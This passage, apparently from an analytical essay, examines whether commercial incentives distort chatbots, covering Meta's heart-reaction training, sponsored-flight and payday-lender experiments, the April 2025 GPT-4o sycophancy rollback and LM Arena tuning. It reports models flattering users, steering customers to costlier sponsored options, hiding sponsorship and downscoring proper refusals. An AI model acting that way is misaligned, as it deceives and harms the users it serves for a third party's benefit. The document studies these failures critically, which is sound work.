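Most of the experiments above used small models and artificial audiences, and none took place inside a product. By contrast, in a paper from Meta, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on heart reactions that real users had given to answers from the Meta AI chatbot.

The team wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and connected to long-term satisfaction, which it judged partly by whether new users were still active in their second week. Users whose share of first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up, and the team chose hearts. This link does not show that hearts cause anyone to stay, because people who already like a product probably both leave more hearts and come back more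 often.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the moderate model got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive one got 28% more. Only about one message in a thousand normally gets a heart, so even the larger increase would be roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

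Both trained versions scored lower than the baseline on helpfulness and safety, and the more aggressively trained one lost more helpfulness. The most visible change in the answers was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. When the training pushed too hard for hearts, the model began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye.

The reward model also learned to give proper refusals lower scores, since people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Han and colleagues tried removing such examples from the data with a simple filter, but saw little improvement. They decided against any major filtering and relied on the separate safety score to compensate. The objection that developers would filter the data is therefore only partly right, because this team tried to and then had a reasonable argument for not doing so.

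Nobody at Meta seems to have wanted a less helpful or less safe chatbot. The paper's stated aim is to give people "utility, delight, and trust", and the team published the losses along with the gains. But it described the results generously. The team wrote in the introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", although both scores fell in the reported results. The losses may have been small enough to justify that wording, but a team hoping for more hearts would find it easy to conclude that they were.

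The experiment did not measure whether users were worse off. Some people want a cheerful chatbot, and a lower score from a helpfulness model may mean only that paid raters and ordinary users disagree. Han and colleagues make this argument themselves, noting that raters follow researchers' guidelines and may not share users' priorities. The argument is strongest for tone, which users can judge for themselves. It is weakest for refusals, because a user who wants a dangerous answer is a poor judge of whether the model should give it.

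### Where money enters

These experiments show that developers can get deceptive or flattering behaviour they never asked for. El and Zou told their models to be truthful, and disinformation still rose in some cases. A model's deception can therefore be explained without assuming that anyone at the company acted in bad faith. The experiments can't show directly that profit changes what a company trains for, because none of them varied what the developers stood to gain.

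A commercial incentive could still affect which reward signal a company chooses. Williams and colleagues give several reasons why companies are drawn to users' ratings. The ratings cost nothing to collect and help a company tailor its chatbot to each user, and pleasing users can also increase use of the product. A university would also like free ratings, but increased use would appeal mainly to a business.

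Meta's choice of hearts over thumbs-up is the clearest example. Part of the case for hearts was that they predicted whether users would stay, which matters most to an organisation with a product to sell. A university laboratory might have asked users a month later whether the advice had helped. A team at Meta could have decided against such a follow-up because it was slow and expensive, without thinking about revenue.

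## Experiments on models told that a seller pays the company

Advertising can affect a chatbot's answers without further training, because a company that wants to promote a seller can say so in the system prompt. Several research teams have written such prompts for models acting as travel or shopping assistants and counted how often customers got worse advice.

### The sponsored flight

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven ways a chatbot can put a sponsor ahead of its user. It can recommend a more expensive sponsored product, bring up a sponsored product unasked, describe it too favourably, or leave out its price or that it is sponsored. It can also advertise a service the user doesn't need, or one that will harm the user. The list draws on advertising law and on linguists' rules for cooperative conversation, such as saying no more than the listener needs.

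In the main test, 23 models acted as the assistant on a flight-booking website. The system prompt named three sponsoring airlines and included an instruction to favour them, which in one version read "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model could choose between two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $699. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each condition and picked the sponsors at random, so the sponsored airlines were no better on average than the others.

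Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost about twice as much. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Two other wordings of the system prompt gave similar results.

The models usually treated poorer customers better. Some trials described a customer who seemed rich, such as a neurosurgeon or a law firm partner, and others described one who seemed poor, such as a warehouse worker or a single parent. When the customer seemed poor, only 8 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. But the poorer customers were also flying to deal with a family or work emergency, while most of the richer ones were going to a concert, on holiday or to see friends. The trials therefore can't separate the effect of wealth from the effect of the reason for the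 trip.

A follow-up test separated the two by giving the model the customer's total funds and the website's commission, which was 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price. Wu and colleagues fitted a formula to each model's choices:

P = σ(α + β(c − s)/w + γrs)

P is the chance that the model recommends the sponsored flight, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The sponsored flight costs s and the cheaper one c, the customer has w dollars, and r is the commission rate. α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. A model with a high β recommends the sponsored flight less often when the extra cost is large compared with the customer's funds. An extra $750 is 15% of the funds of a customer with $5,000, but only 1.5% for a customer with $50,000. A model with a high γ recommends the sponsored flight more often when the commission is larger.

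With both terms on comparable scales, one more unit of harm to the customer cut the odds that Gemini 3 Pro would make a sponsored recommendation by a factor of 13 (β = 2.57), while one more unit of commission raised them by 1% (γ = 0.01). For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, the same changes cut the odds by a factor of about 2.2 (β = 0.81) and raised them by a factor of about 1.4 (γ = 0.35). Most models responded to the customer's funds, but fewer responded consistently to the commission.

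A model trying to earn money for the website should have responded differently to a 1% commission than to a 20% one. Most of these models seem to have followed the request to favour sponsors without calculating how much that would earn. But as Wu and colleagues point out, a model that nearly always recommends the sponsored flight can't recommend it much more often when the commission rises.

AI models may also recommend more expensive options to richer customers when there is no sponsor. Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals* describes 325,000 trials by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Cisco, in which 13 models chose flights, health insurance and degree courses for fictional people. Eight models systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier people without being told to. According to The News International's *AI Chatbots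 push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*, Claude Opus 4.8 had the widest gap, at $198 a flight. The gap shrank to $20 when the customer asked for the cheapest flight. OpenAI replied that the version of ChatGPT in the study differs from its consumer shopping product.

The sponsorship may not explain all of the difference between rich and poor users in the flight test. Some of it could come from assumptions about rich people that models learned as a side effect of training, not from a commercial incentive.

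### What the models left out

In a second test, the customer had already chosen the cheaper airline and asked to book it. Many models brought up the sponsored flight anyway. GPT-5.1 with reasoning did so in about 94% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops in any of the answers. But Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight as the better one about 95% of the time. A fair assistant should have done so less than half the time, because the sponsors were chosen at random and their flights cost more.

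When the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out its price in 21% of cases on average and the sponsorship in 65%. Wu and colleagues call this concealment, but the system prompt contained no instruction to hide anything and the customer did not ask who was paying. Customers still lacked a fact they needed to decide how far to trust the suggestion.

A third test used a milder system prompt, which asked the model to promote certain companies "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". In one version, the user needed help with a maths problem and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. All ten models in this test tried to solve the problem themselves, but many also added an advertisement. In the other version, the user was short of money, for example for rent or a brother's insulin, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high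 cost. Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders more than 60% of the time.

| | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Described the sponsored flight as better, when mentioning it | 93–97% | 18–51% | 3–34% | 0–4% |
| Did not mention the sponsorship | 35–38% | 81–99% | 65–74% | 95–100% |
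| Advertised a study service after a maths question | 47% | 0% | 39% | 25% |
| Recommended a payday lender | over 60% | over 60% | over 60% | 0–1% |

The ranges include results for richer and poorer customers and, where Wu and colleagues tested both, for answers with and without reasoning. Claude 4.5 Opus did best on three of the five measures but worst on mentioning the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast did best on that measure. GPT-5.1 never advertised a study service but often recommended a payday lender. A company that ran only one of these tests before launch could easily conclude that its model handled sponsors well.

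### A second team repeats the test

In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They ran 100 trials per model for each experiment. On the flight test, the rate of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. It averaged 47% for the open-weight models and 53% for the two OpenAI models.

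Maier and colleagues conclude that the original study's central claims replicated, which is fair for the general pattern. But only 3 of their 12 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, compared with 18 of 23 in the original study. Most of the 12 had not been tested there, and several were much smaller. When the models brought up the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly in about 70% of cases, as often as in the original study.

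The team's first attempt at the reproduction went badly wrong, although they had followed the published description. They used a second AI model to classify each answer but limited its output to 64 tokens. It used all of them on reasoning before reaching a verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%. Some models also returned their answers in a different data field from the one the program read, and the program stored those answers as blank. Disclosure was mismeasured because the classifying model could see the assistant's private reasoning, which repeated the words "sponsoring partners" from the system prompt, and it counted this as telling the customer. Measured concealment was therefore 3%, whereas the team had expected about 96% based on the original paper.

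None of these mistakes produced an error message. A company that made the first or third in its own tests would have got reassuring results, and a team hoping for them would have had little reason to look for the mistake.

Maier and colleagues also looked for remedies that customers could use themselves. The best was a request, about thirty tokens long, for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero for the OpenAI models. With both prices side by side, the models nearly always chose the cheaper flight. The request helps only customers who think to make it, and in a real shop someone also has to decide which products go into the table.

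A table doesn't help someone when the only option suggested is harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lending in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the team counted any answer containing phrases such as "payday loan", even if it warned against one. The team checked 30 random answers and estimated the overcount at below 2%, but 30 answers are too few to support that estimate. Even if none of the 30 were warnings, the true share of warnings could plausibly be as high as 10%.

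### Whether the models only followed instructions

An article on the travel blog View from the Wing, *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objects that Wu and colleagues showed only that language models follow instructions, which is good for safety. It adds that the cheapest flight is not always the best, since a rich traveller might gladly pay more to fly Emirates than British Airways.

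A preference for better airlines cannot explain why the models favoured whichever airline was the sponsor, because Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random. Emirates was as likely to be the cheap option as the expensive one. Price is still a crude measure of what a customer wants.

To the objection that the models were only following instructions, Wu and colleagues reply that Claude 4.5 Opus had the same prompt about payday lenders as the other models and almost never recommended one. Models can therefore weigh the harm to the user before they promote a sponsor. Yashee's *As chatbots serve ads, what is the conflict* quotes Ryan Liu, one of the researchers, as saying that older advertising systems did what the company ordered, while chatbots have some autonomy in what they say. The wording of the third test also counts against the objection. A model that had followed its instructions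 exactly would have promoted a study service only when the user needed one, and a user doesn't need a tutoring website for a problem that the chatbot has just solved.

Wu and colleagues also added a sentence to the flight prompt instructing the model to act only in the customer's interests, only in the website's, or equally in both. Many models shifted in the direction of the instruction, though often only partly. DeepSeek-R1 recommended the sponsored flight to at least 51% of poorer customers whichever sentence it received. All but one of the added sentences made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend the sponsored flight much more often, and their rates often passed 90% even when they were instructed to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, when it answered without extended reasoning, recommended the sponsored flight less often even when instructed to serve only the website.

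The objection is right that the experiment is not evidence that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok steer their users towards sponsors. Someone deliberately wrote the commercial wish into the prompt, so the experiment measures how well a model resists it. It cannot show a model drifting towards its developer's commercial interests when nobody intends it. If a real website used this prompt, it would be deliberately choosing the distortion.

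A developer acting in good faith could still help cause this distortion earlier, when it trains the model. A developer that sells models to businesses has an honest commercial reason to train them to follow a business's instructions, since a bank or an airline cannot use a chatbot that ignores them. A model trained to be obliging may then pass on whatever the business wants, including advice that costs the business's customers money, even if nobody at the developer wanted that result or had sponsored flights in mind.

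The large differences between models suggest that training matters, but they don't show that revenue explains the training. One comparison is evidence against that explanation, though it covers only one company and doesn't settle the question. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, so it should have the strongest incentive to make a compliant model, but Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the four leading models to recommend the sponsored flight.

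### Sponsors that the instructions do not mention

A seller can also influence a model through the information the model reads during a task. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks for a user, such as shopping, in a simulated online shop. The shop placed promoted products near the top of the search results and labelled them as sponsored. GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, bought the best product every time in an ordinary shop but only 63.3% of the time in this one. When the researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot, purchases of it rose from 0 to 48 out of 60 trials.

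In *CAVEAT*, the seller's money goes to the shop, not the model's developer. The developer has no incentive to weaken its own agent in this way, so the agent's poor purchases look more like an ordinary flaw than a distortion caused by commercial incentives.

However, some developers may soon earn a share of such sales. According to Search Engine Journal's *Shopify Now Lets Stores Pay The Company Behind Your AI Shopping Agent* (2026), the e-commerce company Shopify has begun a preview scheme that pays an agent's developer 0.3% of the order when a shopper buys a promoted product. Stores can offer more, and the agent then receives the total commission alongside the product's price and rating. This closely resembles the commission test by Wu and colleagues, except that they had already used the system prompt to ask the model to favour sponsors. To isolate the commission's effect, researchers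 could show agents the same products with and without the commission figure and not mention it anywhere else.

Agents may also not know that a seller has paid, and even a model trained to be honest cannot pass on a disclosure it never received. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched public servers that supply agents with tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Fewer than 1% of the 101,363 servers they could open showed any sign of advertising. But of the 6,499 advertisements they examined, only 9.3% carried an explicit label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure they looked for.

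*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes work in which Wadi and Ma change whom a shopping agent acts for. Comparing an agent that works for the shopper with one that works for the seller can separate the effect of the agent's role from the effect of the products on offer.

The other design, used in the audit *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026), involves no outside sponsor. The audit asks models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google which AI model a user should choose for tasks such as coding and mathematics, and checks whether they favour their own developer's models. This is more directly relevant to unintended distortion, because a model could learn such a preference in training without anyone asking for it.

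A model's preference for its own developer's products can have causes other than a commercial incentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude recommends Claude for coding 60% of the time. That could be good advice if Claude is the best choice. If models from the other two companies recommend Claude only 40% of the time, the extra 20 points look like favouritism, but the developer may have trained Claude on many documents about its own products so that it could answer questions about them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* also notes that language models acting as judges prefer their own output, and a university's model might do the same.

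### Whether users notice

Market pressure can discourage sponsored answers only if users can recognise them. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) points out that the major advertising systems now in use, including ChatGPT's, keep advertisements visibly separate from the chatbot's answer, so researchers have had to build their own chatbots to study advertisements inside answers.

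Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) made a website that looked like ChatGPT for their study *GenAI Advertising*, later renamed *Ads that Talk Back*. Their system identified the topic of each conversation, built a profile of the user from earlier messages, and picked a product to match. It then instructed the model to work the product into its answer. The 179 participants used a chatbot with no advertisements, one with unlabelled advertisements, or one with a notice that it carried advertising.

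Even with the notice, 49% of participants did not detect any advertisements. That percentage matches 29 people in a group of 59, about a third of the sample, so the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. Many participants saw the chatbot mention products but did not think of this as advertising. Very few clicked on the notice, and several asked the chatbot about the products or how it made money. Once they knew about the advertising, participants called it manipulative and intrusive.

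Advertisements in a conversation can also change what people choose. Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 people to pick an e-book from a catalogue in which one title in five was secretly sponsored. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, 61% chose a sponsored book, nearly three times the usual share, according to City News Service's *AI Shopping Assistants That May Have Their Own Agendas*. Adding a "sponsored" label lowered this only to 55.5%. It is uncertain how much this harmed the readers, because when participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, those the chatbot had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep the book.

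Participants in Tang and colleagues' study found answers with unlabelled advertisements more credible and more helpful than answers without any. This is the most worrying result for a company acting in good faith, because in an A/B test the version with hidden advertisements could get higher user ratings as well as more revenue, even though many of those users would not know that they were reading advertisements.

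## Case reports: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the tuning of models for a leaderboard

In April 2025 an A/B test misled OpenAI in a similar way, though no advertising was involved. Users in the test liked an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, so OpenAI launched it. The updated model flattered people so absurdly that they made fun of it online, and the company withdrew it within days.

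Two detailed accounts describe what happened inside OpenAI. The company published one a week after the launch. The other is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's account is the better source on the training. The investigation is more useful on the decision to launch, because OpenAI has reason to present that decision favourably, though some of the investigation's sources spoke anonymously.

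### From a reward signal to a launch

OpenAI's engineers usually tested many small changes to a model separately and then combined them into one update. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

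Testing each change separately can miss this, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a frank answer earns 0.10 more total reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.04 in favour of flattery. The frank answer still scores 0.06 more after any one change, but the flattering answer scores 0.02 more after all three, so training starts to push the model towards flattery.

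According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the engineers made many versions of the update and chose a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users. The winner was a version called HH internally. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI says only that the users who tried the model seemed to like it, and gives no return rate.

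OpenAI then sent HH to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". A team member told the Times that HH felt off. It pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI gave a milder account, writing that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style, although some said the model felt slightly off. Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed sycophancy in Slack but nobody formally reported it as a test result. The difference matters because managers may have dismissed either a vague unease or a specific fault that the company's own rules prohibited. Fortune quotes those rules as saying that the assistant exists to help users, "not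 flatter them or agree with them all the time".

None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The company was working on such a test, and Anthropic had developed its own in 2022. The managers therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few testers' impressions, and they went with the numbers. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

The launch finished on Friday, 25 April. By the weekend, users were posting examples of the flattery. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

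### What a rising return rate can hide

OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, according to Nick Turley, who joined the company in 2022 to help develop products that would make money and later became head of ChatGPT. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the decision was controversial because colleagues used to judging their work by impressive demonstrations did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

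OpenAI defends the measure by saying that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. That is often true, but the company's own research gave it reasons for caution. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes two studies they worked on together in autumn 2024. OpenAI used software to analyse nearly 40 million interactions and combined this with surveys of users. The MIT team ran a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people, comparing features such as voice and text. The trial measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

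People who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use harmed them, because people who are already lonely may use a chatbot more. Either way, a measure based on whether users come back each day counts a user who is becoming dependent as a success.

The studies also found that emotional use of ChatGPT was rare and concentrated in a small group, so averages across all users could miss harm to that group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 100,000 people, that would be about 70 people. An update that raised the number by half would affect 35 more, too few to noticeably lower the overall return rate. If those 35 came back more often, they would raise it slightly.

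### After the rollback

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would instead weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better guide to whether ChatGPT helped someone, but it is also closer to what makes a subscriber renew, so it does not separate users' interests from the company's.

The version OpenAI restored, a late-March update known as GG, was also sycophantic, although OpenAI described it as more balanced. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding.

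GPT-4o remained the default model until August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By February 2026 a California judge had ordered 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides and other harm to be consolidated, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. Lawyers for the victims argue that the company put engagement before safety. How far the chatbot caused these crises is still disputed. One user told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide.

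GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, flattered users less and challenged delusional thinking more. Many users complained that it was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that the backlash forced OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to the company's Slack, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI's earlier code orange, in the spring, was about fixing sycophancy, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains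 In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

Altman went further in December and declared a "code red" in a memo that Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. He told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include the one-click feedback behind GPT-4o's sycophancy. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that training on such signals had produced a "wow" bump in daily use.

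Tangermann goes further than the evidence in concluding, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even if that meant more sycophancy. OpenAI told the Journal that it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback against expert review. In his memo, Altman also postponed work on advertising to focus on improving ChatGPT, which would be an odd choice for a company interested only in quick revenue.

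Palazzolo and Drew report in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* that ChatGPT reached 910 million weekly users, but OpenAI's leaders had hoped for a billion by the end of 2025. GPT-5's cooler tone may have contributed to the shortfall, though Google's Gemini was also improving quickly at the time. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says it took account of users who missed GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it now lets users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

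OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Company officials said in internal meetings that they had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it on a given day, so withdrawing it cost the company much less than it would have in August 2025.

### How later models score

OpenAI's models became less sycophantic after GPT-4o. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a third-party listing by Wizwand, scores models on how common sycophancy was on a fixed set of questions. GPT-4o scored 14.5, the main version of GPT-5 scored 5.2, and its reasoning version scored 4.

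Tests based on conversations give less reassuring results than tests based on fixed questions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit that tested chatbots through the interface ordinary users see, found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. When the researchers tested GPT-5 through the programming interface for software developers, they got the opposite results to a similar test two months earlier, so any single score may soon be out of date.

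Progress at other companies has been uneven. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models and found average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was too large to be chance, though small in practical terms, and Gemini 3.0 only brought the score back close to that of 2.0. Anthropic's own automated audit scores sycophancy from 1 (least) to 10. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged 1.60.

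Even recent models have trouble when a user keeps pressing. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had an AI model play a user who sent five messages, adapting each one to the previous reply. The user might be a team lead who wants the chatbot to agree that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A good answer acknowledges the user's frustration but does not accept the accusation without evidence. *FIGS* scored sympathy and agreement separately, because earlier tests had often counted ordinary sympathy as flattery.

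The researchers tested eight widely used models. The models tended to give in gradually, or to become cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first. The test probably exaggerates how often this happens in normal use, because the researchers wrote two scenarios for each situation and preferred the one that another model had failed. But the results show why a company might struggle to remove flattery without also removing the warmth that users missed in GPT-5.

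The sycophancy that remains may do less harm than GPT-4o's history suggests. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the ordinary chatbot favoured users' initial leanings, yet talking to it moved their decisions 0.22 standard deviations away from those leanings on average. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted the opposite. The chatbot apparently gave people enough new information to outweigh its flattery. However, the experiment covered decisions about investing or sharing money. It did not cover conversations with someone who is losing touch with reality, which are very different.

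### Tuning for a leaderboard

Altman wrote in his December memo that better use of user signals should, for example, put OpenAI "at the top of things like LM arena". LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models based on these votes. Developers earn nothing directly from winning a vote, but journalists and the AI industry follow the ranking closely, so a high place can help a company win customers and funding.

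GPT-4o rose to the top of the LM Arena ranking in May 2024 with record scores. According to the Journal report that Low reproduces, OpenAI achieved this by training the model on users' preferences between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed side by side millions of times a day. People who worked on early versions said that heavy training of this kind brought little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one of these versions anonymously on LM Arena, it did far better than expected. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

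Other companies also used the site to tune and select their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million contests between 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the site let a few large companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta privately tested 27 versions in a single month before it launched its Llama 4 models.

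Choosing the best of 27 scores raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. If each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the 27 errors averages about 20 points, so the published score would be about 20 points too high. In reality the versions also differ, and part of the winner's lead is genuine. But some of that lead will come from whatever appeals to the site's visitors, as in the earlier example of twenty updates.

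Companies can also train on the site's questions and votes. Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in one model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a set of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They conclude that the gain mostly reflects fitting the model to the site rather than better general quality. Some of it may still be real improvement, since the questions come from real people. The large developers have far more of this data. OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received less than a third combined.

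Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site and had complained that its models appeared there too rarely. They disclose this, and their co-authors come from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. Their interest is a reason to check the charge of unfairness carefully, but it has little bearing on the arithmetic of picking the best score.

The site also did not guarantee that the version it ranked was the one the public could use. For Llama 4, Meta submitted a variant tuned for conversation but released a different one.

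That submission looks deliberate, because someone had to tune the variant and enter it. The people involved may have thought they were showing what the model could do, but users who relied on the ranking were choosing a model they could not get. Private testing is easier to reconcile with good faith, because a team that compares 27 versions and keeps the best one will see this as careful work.

The website's organisers are a clearer example of people who may have caused a distortion without meaning to. The site began as an academic project, and Singh and colleagues suggest that its problems may have built up gradually through successive design choices and concessions to large developers. Each concession could have seemed reasonable, for instance because a company's new model would attract more visitors. This resembles Lessig's dependence corruption, although here the large companies supplied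 popular models and not necessarily money.

### Testing the three explanations

OpenAI probably did not set out to flatter users for revenue with its April 2025 update. Its published rules prohibited sycophancy, and it withdrew the update almost as soon as the public complained. Some employees had expected harm. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But a warning from one part of the company does not show that the people who approved the launch believed it.

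The later decision to keep GPT-4o is harder to excuse as a mistake. In October 2025 Altman said publicly that the model was harming some users, yet OpenAI kept offering it to subscribers for four more months. His stated reason was that other users loved it. A company can sincerely believe that adults should be able to choose such a product, as some OpenAI staff had argued about companion chatbots in 2020. But OpenAI knew about the harm by then, so the case for an unintended distortion rests on the April launch.

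A non-profit laboratory that trained on the same ratings would probably have produced the same model. Nothing in OpenAI's description of the training depends on revenue, and neither does the proof by Shapira and colleagues that training can amplify a preference for agreement. Pulipaka and colleagues write that even carefully filtered training data can produce sycophancy, and that nobody has yet found a way to prevent it during training. Conlon and Schwardmann found sycophancy in models from companies that earn their money in different ways. On this evidence, sycophancy is a technical problem that a developer can have whether or not it needs to make a profit.

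The same laboratory might also have launched HH. Its managers would have weighed good test results and satisfied users against a few colleagues' bad feeling. Trusting the users would not have been foolish. Many people would say that a developer should not put its own staff's taste above its users' preferences.

The quick reversal is also evidence that customers can discipline a company, and that commercial pressure does not always favour flattery. OpenAI finished rolling back the update about four days after it finished launching it, and its reputation suffered enough that it changed how it reviews updates.

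But users complained about HH because its flattery was ridiculous. GG's was milder, and GPT-4o stayed in place for more than three months after the rollback. OpenAI quickly reversed both the flattering update and the removal of GPT-4o when many users complained loudly, so it did not simply fix its costly mistakes faster than its profitable ones. The company seems to have corrected whatever its users noticed and disliked, which is how market discipline should work, but it was slower to correct flattery that people enjoyed or could not recognise.

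The technical explanation accounts better for why HH existed than for why OpenAI launched it. The team responsible for noticing problems of tone warned of one, but OpenAI gave more weight to measurements that included how often users came back. It had started to track that figure closely when it turned a research demonstration into a business, despite colleagues who doubted the point of doing so. A non-profit might have collected the same thumbs-up ratings but would have had less reason to treat daily returns as a sign of success. Commercial incentives could therefore have influenced the decision even if nobody thought about revenue that week, because they had already influenced which numbers the managers looked at.

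This remains an inference. The four employees said that HH brought people back more often, not that OpenAI launched it for that reason. Users also preferred HH's answers when they compared them, and that alone might have been enough reason to launch it. Better evidence would be an update that users rated highly but returned to less, with a record of what the managers did next.

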